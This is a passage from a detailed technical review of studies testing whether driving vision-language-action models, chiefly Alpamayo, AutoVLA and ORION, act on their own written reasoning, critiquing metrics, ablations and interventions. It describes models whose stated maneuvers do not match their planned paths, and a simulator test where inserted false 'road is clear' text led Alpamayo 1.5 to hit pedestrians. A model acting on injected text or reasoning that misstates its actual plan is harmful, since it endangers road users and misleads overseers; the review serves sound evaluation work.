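Most of the other scenes are less dramatic, because "rare" here largely means rare in nuScenes. About 88 percent of nuScenes was recorded by day, so night driving counts as rare. Overtaking at more than 100 km/h also counts, because the top speed in nuScenes is about 60 km/h. Both are common on real roads. The intersection scenes are an exception and deliberately include ordinary driving, because an intersection offers several reasonable paths and so tests whether a model follows its instruction.

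### Turning sentences and positions into the same labels

To compare a trace with a trajectory, the software describes each with four actions, one for speed and one for steering in both the first three seconds and the last two. The five speed labels range from "decelerate strongly" to "accelerate strongly", and the five steering labels range from "steer to the left" to "steer to the right".

For the trace, a small language model converts the relevant text into an embedding *z*. The software then picks the label *c* whose reference embedding μ points in the most similar direction:

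label = the *c* that maximizes cos(*z*, μ_c)

"Slow down a little" should therefore end up as "decelerate slightly".

For each period, the software calculates the trajectory's average acceleration and the car's final sideways distance from a straight line along its starting heading. The thresholds depend on speed.

| Label | Up to 60 km/h | Above 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate or decelerate slightly | more than 0.6 m/s² | more than 1.2 m/s² |
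| Accelerate or decelerate strongly | at least 2.5 m/s² | at least 5.0 m/s² |
| Steer slightly | at least 0.5 m | at least 0.2 m |
| Steer | at least 1.5 m | at least 0.6 m |

Suppose a model approaching the half-closed lane outputs "decelerate slightly" and "steer slightly to the left" for the first three seconds, then "maintain the current speed" and "steer straight". If its trajectory goes straight at a constant speed throughout, only the last two actions match, so its coherence score is 2/4, or 0.5.

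### Scoring paths against several possible maneuvers

Wagner and colleagues also needed to judge whether a path was good. Distance from the human driver's path can't determine this, so they gave each scene three reference paths from these five categories.

| Reference path | Points |
|---|---|
| The human expert's path | 10 |
| The expert's path at about 20 percent higher or lower speed | 7 |
| A reasonable maneuver that ignores the instruction | 4 |
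| Leaving the road without crashing | 1 |
| Crashing | 0 |

The multi-maneuver score (MMS) multiplies the points of the reference most similar to the planned path by how similar the two are, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the paper's example, the car should turn left, and the planned path most resembles a reference that makes the turn too slowly. That reference is worth 7 points and the similarity is 0.75, so the path scores 7 × 0.75 = 5.25. It would lose a point for changing its acceleration much more abruptly than the reference, and another for taking a more winding route.

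A path with a similarity of at least 0.4 to its closest reference gets 0 points if that reference is a crash and 1 if that reference leaves the road. A path that doesn't continue the car's current motion also gets 0. Most other paths that fit no reference well get 3.5, minus any comfort penalty.

That default score is very common. Alpamayo 2 has the highest mean of the ten models, 5.06, but its median is 3.5. The medians suggest that many paths resembled none of the references closely, and nobody checked whether those paths were safe. Wagner and colleagues interpret the means of around 4 as a sign that the typical path is safe but ignores the instruction. However, a path that hits something could still score 3.5, because a scene with three references may not have a crash among them.

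MMS is also an open-loop measure, so other road users don't react to the plan. Wagner and colleagues reply that they chose scenes where the car mainly has to react to its surroundings, and that using several references allows for more than one reaction. They also compared MMS with closed-loop driving scores in a simulator and found a correlation of 0.59, against −0.45 for distance from the expert's path (negative because a larger distance is worse). The correlation is stronger for MMS, but it still accounts for only about a third of the variation, and all the paths compared came from a single driving model.

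This weakness affects any claim about whether the stated maneuver or the planned trajectory was better, but not the mismatch rates, because checking whether a trace matches its own trajectory doesn't require a simulator.

### Agreement in 3 to 50 percent of scenes

Of the ten models, four are built for driving, three are "embodied" models trained to reason about physical surroundings, and three are general-purpose. The table shows how often all four actions matched and the average match rate for a single action. The fourth column shows how often all four would match if each action matched independently at that average rate.

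| Model | All four match (%) | Average per action (%) | All four if independent (%) | MMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50.3 | 67 | 20 | 3.65 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 43.5 | 77 | 35 | 4.40 |
| OneVL | 39.1 | 77 | 35 | 3.91 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.9 | 73 | 28 | 4.05 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33.4 | 71 | 25 | 4.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.7 | 61 | 14 | 3.57 |
| AutoVLA | 28.6 | 59 | 12 | 3.13 |
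| Alpamayo 1.5 | 15.9 | 61 | 14 | 4.69 |
| Alpamayo 2 (Super) | 14.0 | 56 | 10 | 5.06 |
| Molmo2-ER | 2.7 | 50 | 6 | 2.15 |

The trajectory planned by Alpamayo 2, the best planner, fully matched its stated maneuvers in only 14 percent of scenes. Individual actions matched 56 percent of the time, so a low rate of full agreement is expected. Four independent actions that each matched at that rate would all match only about 10 percent of the time. The mismatches in the other 86 percent of scenes were not necessarily severe, because a difference of degree also counts as a mismatch. If a car in town was supposed to steer "slightly" left, a shift of 1.4 metres passes and a shift of 1.6 metres fails.

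Agreement is much higher when people judge the maneuver as a whole. In the hand-checked collection, Yu and colleagues looked only at reliable traces and found that Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory matched the stated maneuver in 74 percent of pairs, compared with 15.9 percent here. The scenes also differ, so the stricter comparison here may not explain the whole gap.

The figure for Cosmos-Reason2 may be too high. When a model writes unreadable coordinates or copies the car's past trajectory, the software substitutes a straight path at constant speed. Copying was common in Cosmos-Reason2 and Molmo2-ER. If the substitute also counts toward the coherence score, as the paper's discussion of formatting errors suggests, a model that writes "maintain the current speed" and "steer straight" can get full agreement without planning a usable path.

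Some of the agreement is also coincidental, because the stated maneuver and the planned trajectory will often both be to continue as before. Pairing each reasoning trace with a trajectory from another scene would show how much is coincidental, but the study doesn't include this control.

The mismatches also occurred when the three general-purpose models reasoned in Spanish or Chinese. All four actions matched in 21 to 42 percent of scenes.

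### Sentences the software may misread

Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that a poor text classifier could produce false mismatches. They tested theirs on reworded commands in English, Spanish and Chinese, and it averaged 0.95 out of 1, slightly ahead of a driving-specific language model more than 20 times its size. They also found that counting the classifier's second choice as a match raised the coherence scores only a little, which means few mismatches were borderline.

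These replies are convincing for the general-purpose and embodied models. Their prompt lists the ten possible commands and tells them to copy the wording exactly, so there is little to misread. Alpamayo receives no such list and writes a single sentence in its own style. One example from Manalu and colleagues is "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side". This sentence gives no speed and no plan for the last two seconds, and it contains both "left" and "right". The study doesn't explain how the software gets four actions from such a sentence, and none of the ten labels means "not stated".

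Some of Alpamayo's apparent incoherence could come from the classifier. Counting second choices adds 11 points to the average match rate for both Alpamayo models, which removes about a quarter of their mismatches, but adds only 1 point for Cosmos-Reason2 and Molmo2-ER. On the 100 validation scenes, it raises Alpamayo 2's match rate from 53 to 71 percent.

### Steering labels on a bend

The steering rule measures from a straight line, not from the lane, so following a curve counts as steering. On a gentle bend of radius *R*, a car that follows its lane for a distance *d* ends up about *d*²/(2*R*) to the side of that line.

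At 50 km/h, a car covers 42 metres in three seconds. On a bend with a radius of 580 metres, it moves 1.5 metres sideways in that time, which is enough for the label "steer to the right". At 100 km/h, a bend with a radius of 5.8 kilometres is enough for the label. The sideways acceleration there is about 0.13 m/s², little more than one percent of gravity, so the driver would hardly notice the bend.

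On a bend, a model's wording can create a false mismatch. A model that writes "steer to the right" to follow a right-hand bend will match, and one of the human experts who described the scenes used "steer" this way. But a model that writes "keep lane" will probably get the label "steer straight" and fail, even though its planned trajectory stays in the lane. Alpamayo often writes about lanes, so bends may lower its scores more than those of models that choose from a list of steering commands. Measuring sideways movement from the center of the lane, as Yu and colleagues did, would avoid the problem.

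The rule is also sensitive to small errors at the start of a path. It takes the initial heading from two positions 0.2 seconds apart, and any sideways error in the second position grows roughly 15-fold over three seconds. Above 60 km/h, an error of about 1.4 centimetres can change the label from "straight" to "slightly left". The general-purpose models write their coordinates as text, to the nearest centimetre.

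The first version of the study reported steering and speed separately, but the latest version doesn't. In the three models first tested, the text and path labels matched in 32 to 83 percent of cases for speed but only 12 to 22 percent for steering. Choosing one of five steering labels at random would match 20 percent of the time. Scores this low suggest that the labels conflict systematically, though poor coordinates could also be responsible. The latest version tests ten different models, so the gap between speed and steering may not hold for them.

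### Driving the stated actions

A mismatch alone doesn't show whether the words or the path were better. To find out, Wagner and colleagues took the four actions from each trace and executed them with a kinematic bicycle model, a simple set of equations that treats the car as if it had one front and one rear wheel. Every 0.2 seconds, the equations update the position (*x*, *y*), heading θ and speed *v*:

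x → x + 0.2 · v · cos θ

y → y + 0.2 · v · sin θ

θ → θ + 0.2 · v · tan δ / 3.21

v → v + 0.2 · a

Here *a* is the acceleration, δ is the angle of the front wheel, and 3.21 metres is the distance between the axles. Each command has a fixed value that the researchers tuned on their training scenes. At up to 60 km/h, "decelerate slightly" means braking at 1.29 m/s², "steer slightly to the left" means aiming for a point about 1 metre to the left, and "steer to the left" means aiming for a point 3.3 metres to the left.

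If a car travelling at 10 metres per second at the half-closed lane followed "decelerate slightly" and "steer slightly to the left", after three seconds it would be about 25 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left, and it would have slowed to about 6 metres per second. The model's plan would have taken it 30 metres straight ahead.

The next table compares driving by the stated maneuvers with driving by the planned trajectories. The last column shows how often the stated maneuvers scored higher when the two disagreed, excluding ties.

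| Model | MMS, own path | MMS, stated actions | Stated actions win (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-ER | 2.15 | 3.49 | 79.8 |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.90 | 86.0 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 4.42 | 80.0 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 3.65 | 4.01 | 75.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.57 | 3.89 | 85.1 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 4.40 | 4.55 | 67.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.18 | 4.31 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.05 | 4.10 | 60.5 |
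| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.30 | 46.2 |
| Alpamayo 2 (Super) | 5.06 | 4.69 | 37.9 |

Executing the stated actions improved the average scores of eight models, although the gains for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash were no larger than the variation between runs. Both Alpamayo models scored lower.

The win rates may be based on a small share of the scenes, because they exclude ties and the paper doesn't report how many there were. Two different paths can tie at 3.5 when neither fits any reference.

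### Poor execution or poor reasoning

Wagner and colleagues describe the problem in the eight models that improved as "a good planner trapped behind a bad decoder", meaning that the model works out a sensible action but fails to turn it into a path. This is plausible for the general-purpose and embodied models, which have to write 25 pairs of coordinates as text, a much harder task than choosing "decelerate slightly".

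But the motion model might have improved their scores even if the reasoning was mediocre, because it starts at the car's actual speed and always produces a smooth, drivable path. AutoVLA's own paths were on average 22 metres from the expert's, so almost any smooth path might have beaten them. The weakest planners gained the most, which fits both explanations. Molmo2-ER gained more than any other model, but its new score of 3.49 is almost exactly the default for a path that matches nothing.

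A simple control would be to give the motion model "maintain the current speed" and "steer straight" in every scene. If these fixed instructions worked nearly as well as the stated actions, the improvement would be weak evidence that the reasoning helped. The study does not report this baseline.

Wagner and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about Alpamayo. They find that it plans well but reasons less well, so it is arguably right not to follow its stated reasoning. The evidence for poorer reasoning is weak, because the test puts Alpamayo at a disadvantage. The commands are coarse, so a detailed path can score higher than a correct command. For example, a driver who needs to move 2 metres to the left has to choose between 1 metre and 3.3. Even the human expert's actions scored only 5.93 when translated into commands and executed by the motion model, while the expert's original path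 would score 10.

The labeling problems also hurt Alpamayo's results here. If the software mislabels Alpamayo's sentence, the motion model executes an action that Alpamayo never stated. For example, if Alpamayo writes "keep lane" on a bend and the software turns this into "steer straight", the motion model drives straight where the lane curves.

Wagner and colleagues suggest that developers could use language-level actions to link reasoning to control, so that the car performs the maneuver stated in the trace. This would address the mismatch at the half-closed lane, but the car would also act on hallucinations such as the green arrow.

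### Removing and scrambling the reasoning

Wagner and colleagues also tested whether the four driving models needed their reasoning to plan. They hid Alpamayo's reasoning trace from its planner, cut AutoVLA's reasoning short, and left out the internal vectors that OneVL uses in place of written steps.

| Model | MMS with reasoning | MMS without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 (Super) | 5.06 | 5.10 |
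| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 |

None of the models got much worse, and three improved slightly. This complicates the study's finding that reasoning models handle rare scenes better. Alpamayo and OneVL outscored the three driving models without written reasoning, which averaged between 2.74 and 3.52, but AutoVLA beat only one of them. Since Alpamayo keeps its lead when its planner has no access to the trace, the lead must come from something else, such as its training data, its size or what it learned from being trained to write reasons.

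*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found something similar by removing information in training. Planning scores changed only slightly without the written reasoning, but dropped sharply without information about the car's own motion and navigation.

Some paths may have improved without the trace while others got worse, leaving the average unchanged. Wagner and colleagues don't report how far individual paths moved.

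In the scrambling test, they raised the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, until the traces became nonsense. Agreement between the traces and the planned paths fell sharply, which was inevitable once the words meant nothing. The planning scores fell much less. However, one published trace starts with "Slow for the" before it breaks down into fragments of code and other languages, so the planner could still have used "Slow", the most important word.

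A planner might also ignore garbled text but respond to a clear, incorrect sentence, so other researchers change the meaning of the reasoning trace instead of garbling it.

The "bad decoder" explanation covers eight models, but six of them were in neither test. Wagner and colleagues write that the tests explain why the paths of all eight don't follow the text they generate, but they removed the reasoning in only two, AutoVLA and OneVL. They scrambled it only in the two Alpamayo models, which are exceptions to the explanation.

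### Why the rates can't be converted into failures per mile

The mismatch rates are shares of scenes that researchers selected from two years of recordings. The 400 test scenes amount to one hour of driving. Converting the rates to failures per mile would require knowing how often such scenes occur on the road, how many mismatches would be dangerous, and how often the next plan would correct the error in time.

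The study also can't show that rare scenes cause more mismatches, because it has no matched set of ordinary scenes. Wagner and colleagues argue that the stated maneuver and planned trajectory agree almost trivially in ordinary driving, where "keep going" fits nearly any simple trajectory. That may well be true, but they didn't measure it. A fair comparison would keep the road, speed and maneuver the same and vary only the unusual element, for example by comparing a lane change around barriers with one into an exit lane. Otherwise, rare scenes may produce more mismatches only because they require more steering and braking.

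The dataset's ordinary intersections could provide a rough first comparison with rare scenes, but neither version of the study reports agreement by scene type. The first version does report planning scores by scene type, and rarity predicts them poorly. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 7.11 at night and 5.10 in construction zones, but only 4.32 at intersections. Wagner and colleagues suggest that intersections were hard because they offer more possible paths.

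Outside researchers initially had little data to check this with. KIT, the Karlsruhe institute that publishes the dataset, first released test scenes and three training examples in March 2026. According to Voxel51's *KITScenes-LongTail Videos*, a repackaged copy of that release, the test scenes came without the human driver's path or the expert reasoning. By November, *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning* (2026) could use the 100 validation scenes with their reference paths. It measured how far other planners strayed from those paths, but not whether the planners followed their own reasoning.

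## Experiments that change the reasoning or the images

To test whether the reasoning text affects the trajectory, an experimenter has to keep the images and motion history fixed, change only the text, and measure how far the trajectory moves. Comparing reasoning traces with trajectories can't show this effect, because the images can influence both.

When *VLADriveBench* replaced the models' reasoning text, Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the new text and ORION did not. Their ordinary outputs had suggested the opposite. ORION's stated intention to speed up, hold its speed or slow down agreed with its action 74 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the scene and the distance. Alpamayo 1.5's agreement rate fell as low as 13 percent on the approach to a stopped car, partly because its own car had braked early and was already crawling while its reasoning still called for braking.

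### Replacing the trace

Manalu and colleagues fed four models altered versions of their own reasoning. They tested AutoVLA and ORION on 799 DriveLM scenes, and AutoVLA, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 on 349 recorded driving events from an NVIDIA dataset. They kept the images, the car's motion and the random seed the same when they altered the reasoning, and repeated each test with three seeds.

| Edit | What replaces the original text |
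|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing |
| Filler | Meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, of the same length |
| Reversal | A rewritten decision, such as "nudge right" for "nudge left" |
| Negation | A fixed template that denies the decision, such as a clear path and no need to stop |
| Swap | A decision sentence from another scene |

A planner might react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. To allow for this, the researchers also gave each model a harmless paraphrase of its trace and subtracted the effect:

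effect of edit = distance moved after the edit − distance moved after the paraphrase

Both distances are ADEs from the path the model planned with its original text. If a reversal moved a path by 1.0 metre and a paraphrase moved it by 0.4, the effect would be 0.6 metres. For comparison, the researchers also blanked the camera images. The table gives the average effects in metres.

| Model and scenes | Deletion | Filler | Swap | Reversal | Negation | Cameras blanked |
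|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo 1, NVIDIA | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

Reversing Alpamayo 1.5's decision moved its path 0.639 metres farther than paraphrasing the decision did. Blanking the cameras moved the path 3.28 metres, so the reversal's effect was 19.5 percent as large. At the last point of the path, the effects were 2.09 metres for the reversal and 9.26 metres for blanking the cameras.

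This doesn't mean the words account for a fifth of the decision, because blanking the cameras removes almost all of the model's information about the road, while a reversal changes one sentence. The average also doesn't show whether most paths moved a little or a few moved a lot. ADE doesn't measure direction, so a path that swerved left after the text changed to "nudge right" would count as much as one that swerved right.

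Removing the reasoning text or making it meaningless affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing the decision in it. This is probably because both models learned to plan after a full passage of reasoning, and nothing in their training resembled an empty one. For ORION, reversing the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing the text.

Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting its trace moved the path no more than a paraphrase did, but all three edits that changed the decision moved the path by about half a metre or more. This makes sense if the images usually imply the same maneuver as the trace, because the planner can then get the deleted information from the images, while a reversed trace conflicts with them. An experiment that only deletes the text can therefore miss an influence that appears when the text is wrong.

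### Removing the object that the trace names

Manalu and colleagues also changed the images rather than the text. When a model gave an object as its reason in a trace, they erased that object from every camera frame and had the model write a new trace and plan a new path. An image-editing model filled in the background and removed shadows and reflections. They discarded scenes in which some sign of the object remained, such as the red glare from an erased car's taillights. They edited scenes for 157 objects named in Alpamayo 1.5's traces, 164 in Alpamayo 1's and 104 in AutoVLA's.

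The erased object was consistently no longer mentioned in the new traces, so the original mentions depended on the images. The test could include only objects that were actually in the scene, because a hallucinated object can't be erased from an image. The researchers checked whether the erased object had disappeared from the text, which doesn't establish that the new reason was true.

The paths did not always follow the revised text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first planned to nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of its lane. After Manalu and colleagues erased the truck, the model wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but its path stayed roughly the same. They found such cases by inspecting the outputs by hand and give no count, so it isn't clear how common the problem is.

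### Stated left, ended right

In a third test, Manalu and colleagues selected outputs in which the reasoning trace contained a clear decision to move left or right, then checked on which side the path ended. They did not change the reasoning or the images for this test.

| Model and scenes | Paths that ended on the stated side | Share | Gap between the median "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
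| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 66 of 74 | 89% | not reported |
| Alpamayo 1, NVIDIA | 59 of 121 | 49% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA | 71 of 155 | 46% | 0.01 m |

Both Alpamayo models performed at about chance level. But the researchers judged the side only from the path's final sideways position, without accounting for the shape of the lane. The trash-bin example from Yu and colleagues would therefore count as a contradiction, even though the car correctly nudged left within a lane that bent right.

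Bends could hide many nudges in this way. At 50 km/h, a 6.4-second path is about 89 metres long. By the earlier formula for gentle bends, any bend with a radius under about 2.6 kilometres moves the path's endpoint at least 1.5 metres sideways, enough to cancel a 1.5-metre nudge in the other direction.

The shape of the road could explain much of the difference between Alpamayo and AutoVLA. Suppose Alpamayo carried out every stated nudge perfectly, moving 1.5 metres within its lane, and bends shifted the endpoints of its paths left or right at random with a standard deviation of 5 metres. By a rough calculation, only about 62 percent of the paths would end on the stated side, and on curvier roads the figure would be closer to 50 percent.

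Bends in the road can't easily explain the 0.01-metre gap, though. If left and right bends were equally common after both kinds of statement, they would roughly cancel out in the medians, and the two groups should still end about 3 metres apart. The rest of the discrepancy may arise because the endpoint misses temporary movements. For example, a car that nudges around a parked truck may be back in the middle of its lane within 6.4 seconds. Measuring the largest sideways movement from the lane centre along the whole path would show how many contradictions are real. Some surely are, because Yu and colleagues' labellers still found mismatches when they could see the lane.

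AutoVLA's 93 percent is also weaker evidence than it seems. The gap of 7 metres suggests that many of its statements were about turns, which are easy to detect from an endpoint. The model also receives a driving instruction, which could shape both the text and the path. Its path almost always matched the direction in its text, but reversing the decision on the same dataset moved the path only 0.196 metres more than a paraphrase did.

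### False text at every step of a drive

*VLADriveBench* tested how altered reasoning text affects a car as it drives in simulation. Researchers at Uber AV Labs ran ORION, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in the driving simulator CARLA and replaced each model's reasoning trace with a fixed text at every planning step. The two test roads were empty, so any braking for an obstacle would have to come from the text. As a control, the researchers fed each model its own text through the same procedure. In single plans, this left Alpamayo's paths unchanged and shifted ORION's by less than 2 millimetres.

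The table shows the results for Alpamayo 1.5 on the urban road. The second column compares single plans from the same starting point. The other columns compare the distance driven with the distance in an unaltered run, averaged over seven runs.

| Inserted text | One plan, 2 s ahead | Driving, after 2 s | After 4 s | After 5.9 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 0.00 m | 0.0 m | −0.2 m | −0.6 m |
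| Accelerate, the road is clear | +0.08 m | 0.0 m | 0.0 m | +0.2 m |
| Stop for a pedestrian in the lane | −0.35 m | −1.6 m | −7.7 m | −14.9 m |
| Stop for a stationary car in the lane | −0.39 m | −2.1 m | −10.2 m | −20.1 m |

Given false text about a car that wasn't there, Alpamayo 1.5 was an average of 20.1 metres behind its baseline after 5.9 seconds (95 percent confidence interval 17.1 to 23.0 metres). The text shortened any single plan only slightly, but each new plan started at a lower speed and used the same false text again. A natural hallucination would have to persist from plan to plan to have a comparable effect.

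Alpamayo 1 responded in the same directions but more weakly. The stationary-car text shortened its plans by 0.07 metres and the pedestrian text by 0.04. Manalu and colleagues also found that Alpamayo 1.5 responded more consistently to changes in meaning. *VLADriveBench* credits reinforcement learning but notes that Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger backbone and more training data.

On the second road, a suburban street, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck without any false text from the researchers. Its traces described speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and it didn't finish the route in any of four trials. When the researchers replaced its traces with the "accelerate" text, it finished all four. The images were equally unfamiliar in both cases, so the text made the difference. This doesn't prove that the invented speed bumps had stopped the car, because a strong instruction to accelerate might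 also get a car moving that had stopped for another reason. Replacing only the invented obstacle with a neutral statement would be a better test.

Inserting text changed how ORION drove, but the changes did not match the text's meaning. Texts about a pedestrian, an animal or a red light raised the car's average speed from 6.45 to more than 8 metres per second. A text that ORION had written on an earlier run recommended maintaining speed, but inserting it shortened the predicted path three seconds ahead by 0.44 metres. Shuffling its words into nonsense shortened the path by 0.43 metres. Replacing every word with "depicts", which appeared in all of ORION's texts on that road, shortened it by 0.85 metres. Repeating "depicts" 150 times in each of ORION's three answers shortened it by 3.7 metres.

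ORION's planner had apparently learned to react to text length and particular words. Unfamiliar images probably don't explain this, since ORION was trained on data from CARLA. The result agrees with Manalu and colleagues' test on real street scenes, where a reversed decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real recordings, not on simulated images like CARLA's. Its planner may have relied more on the text because the simulated images were hard to interpret. The researchers therefore treat the measured effect sizes as upper bounds, but they expect effects in the same direction on real roads.

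The last experiment placed an obstacle on the road and inserted text stating that the road was clear. Without the false text, Alpamayo 1.5 always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it never hit a stopped car that filled the lane. The researchers conclude that the text can override the images when an obstacle is less prominent. That is plausible, but four trials per setting are too few to tell whether the pedestrian's position mattered, and a car differs from a pedestrian in more than prominence.

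### Damaged images can change both outputs

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, damaged the images instead of controlling the text, as the experiments above did, and recorded the effect on both the explanation and the path. They tested Alpamayo 1 on 1,996 recorded scenes with eight types of damage: two levels of fog, four levels of random noise, darkness, and excess brightness. This gave 15,968 comparisons between a clean scene and a damaged one.

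| Explanation after the damage | Comparisons | Average change in the path |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 10,525 | 4.13 m |
| Changed | 5,443 | 21.82 m |

The paths changed 5.3 times as much when the explanation changed. The distances are not ADEs, however. Priyadershi and Frtunikj square the distance at each of the 64 points, add the squares and take the square root:

D = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²)

If every point moved by the same distance *d*, the result would be √64 · *d*, or 8*d*. A change of 21.8 metres would then correspond to about 2.7 metres per point, and 4.1 metres to about half a metre. The ratio between the two changes is unaffected, but the paper's description of the danger is misleading. It treats a change of more than 5 metres as enough to put a car several lanes out of its own at highway speed, when 5 metres on this measure can mean a shift of little more than 60 centimetres per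 point.

The correlation between the explanation and the path doesn't show that the explanation affected the path. Suppose fog hides a slow truck. The backbone no longer detects the truck, so the model writes that the road is clear instead of "keep distance". The planner reads internal values from the same foggy images, so it may stop slowing down for the same reason. Both outputs would change together even if the planner ignored the text. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that the relationship is a correlation and that both outputs may depend on shared internal values.

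Within each type of image damage, paths changed more when the explanation changed, so the severity of the damage can't explain the whole pattern. In light fog, paths changed 13.5 times as much when the explanation changed as when it stayed the same, and under the heaviest noise they changed 2.7 times as much. But the same fog can hide a distant pedestrian in one scene and nothing important in another, so the scenes with changed explanations may be those that lost the most relevant detail. To separate the causes, a researcher could keep the foggy images but restore the explanations the model wrote for the clean ones. If the path returned to its earlier course, the explanation must have affected it.

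Random variation is another possible common cause. A single changed word counted as a changed explanation, and noise too weak to measurably affect driving accuracy still changed 18 percent of the explanations. Priyadershi and Frtunikj report that nearly all the changes involved an action or an object, so few were simple rewording. But in Mayumu and colleagues' audit, changing only the random seed changed most of the same model's explanations.

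The study also compared Alpamayo 1 with and without written reasoning. On clean images, its error against the human path was 2.01 metres with the reasoning and 2.31 metres without it. The researchers suppressed the reasoning by limiting the model to one token of text, so some of the increase in error could come from the unfamiliar format. The result is consistent with Manalu and colleagues' finding that deletion moved Alpamayo 1's path 0.219 metres more than paraphrasing did.

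### The reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis

*More Than Meets the Eye?* takes the most skeptical position. Its "reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis" is that current training methods produce models that plan from shortcuts, such as the car's recent motion, and write reasoning as a by-product. The researchers trained their own models on DriveMind, a set of about 50,000 scenes from recorded drives. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for these scenes after seeing the path the human driver took, so it may have invented some of the reasoning to fit that path.

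The table shows scores out of 100 for three-second plans. "Motion and route" means the car's current state, its past positions and its navigation goal, all supplied as text.

| Model | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, reasoning, motion and route | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Motion and route only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and reasoning only | 54.56 | 79.19 |
| First model, with a decision from another scene | 92.39 | 92.17 |

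A model that couldn't see the road scored as well as one that could, so these scores are poor evidence that a planner has understood the scene. The last row adds an intervention on a trained model. Manalu and colleagues criticize the study for lacking such a test, but the current version includes one.

The intervention is weaker than it appears because the researchers replaced only the final decision. The rest of the trace still described the correct scene and explained the original maneuver. They also report average scores rather than how far each path moved. Some paths may have changed without affecting the average, especially in easy scenes where several paths score well.

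In another test, the models received the same images but a mirrored history of the car's sideways movement, so a car that had been moving left appeared to have been moving right. The planned maneuvers consistently changed direction. In every sample the researchers inspected, one model still wrote the correct reasoning for the images and then planned the opposite maneuver. This is direct evidence that a false motion history can outweigh a correct explanation in that model.

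The hypothesis fits the test results for ORION and, to a lesser extent, AutoVLA. It doesn't fit those for Alpamayo 1.5, whose paths change when the meaning of its reasoning trace changes.

### Whether the text steers Alpamayo 1.5

Other experiments on Alpamayo 1.5 have found little effect. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, provide a test between deletion and reversal, because their method adjusts how strongly the trace affects the path. At each of the planner's ten refinement steps, they calculate one correction with the trace and one without it, then combine them:

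v = v_without + *w* · (v_with − v_without)

With *w* = 0 the trace has no influence, with *w* = 1 the model behaves normally, and values above 1 exaggerate the trace's effect. In closed-loop driving through 300 reconstructed scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 stayed on the road and caused no collision in 252 scenes with the trace and 243 without it. At-fault collisions rose from 13 to 21 without the trace. The researchers ran each scene only once, and differences this small could be due to chance. In an open-loop test, removing the trace slightly improved the paths.

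The next table sets the main results for Alpamayo 1.5 side by side.

| Study | Change to the trace | Scenes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manalu and colleagues | Decision reversed | 349 recorded events | Path moved 0.639 m more than after a paraphrase |
| Manalu and colleagues | Deleted | The same events | Path moved 0.005 m more than after a paraphrase |
| *VLADriveBench* | False reason to stop at every step | Empty simulated road | Car 20.1 m behind after 5.9 s |
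| Wagner and colleagues | Hidden from the planner | 400 rare scenes | Planning score rose from 4.69 to 4.81 |
| Seo and Joa | Removed | 300 reconstructed scenes | Scenes passed fell from 252 to 243 |
| Chembu and colleagues | Five conflicting texts | One green light | No visible change in the path |

Deleting the reasoning trace and contradicting it test different things, which explains most of the conflict between the results. Deleting the trace shows that Alpamayo 1.5's planner mostly doesn't need it, while contradicting the trace shows that the text can still change the path.

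Differences in outcome measures explain more of the disagreement. The distance between two paths reflects every change in the path, including harmless changes that an average planning score like Wagner and colleagues' can hide.

Repetition explains much of the difference between 0.639 and 20.1 metres. In *VLADriveBench*, the false car shortened a single plan by 0.39 metres at two seconds. If slightly harder braking throughout the plan caused this, the difference would grow with the square of time and reach 0.39 × (6.4 / 2)², or about 4 metres, at the end of a 6.4-second plan. Manalu and colleagues measured an endpoint change of 2.1 metres beyond the paraphrase. The comparison is rough because their edits also changed steering decisions, but the two studies then differ by a factor of about two rather than thirty, which the unfamiliar simulator could explain.

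The result from Chembu and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the others, because they also used contradictory texts and hid the images and the motion history, which left Alpamayo's planner with little but the text to go on. Perhaps the substituted text never reached the planner. Inserting a text that changed the path in another experiment would test this.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the text can change Alpamayo 1.5's path, particularly when it conflicts with the images, but that in most scenes the path would be much the same without the text.

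### Ignoring a correct sentence and obeying a false one

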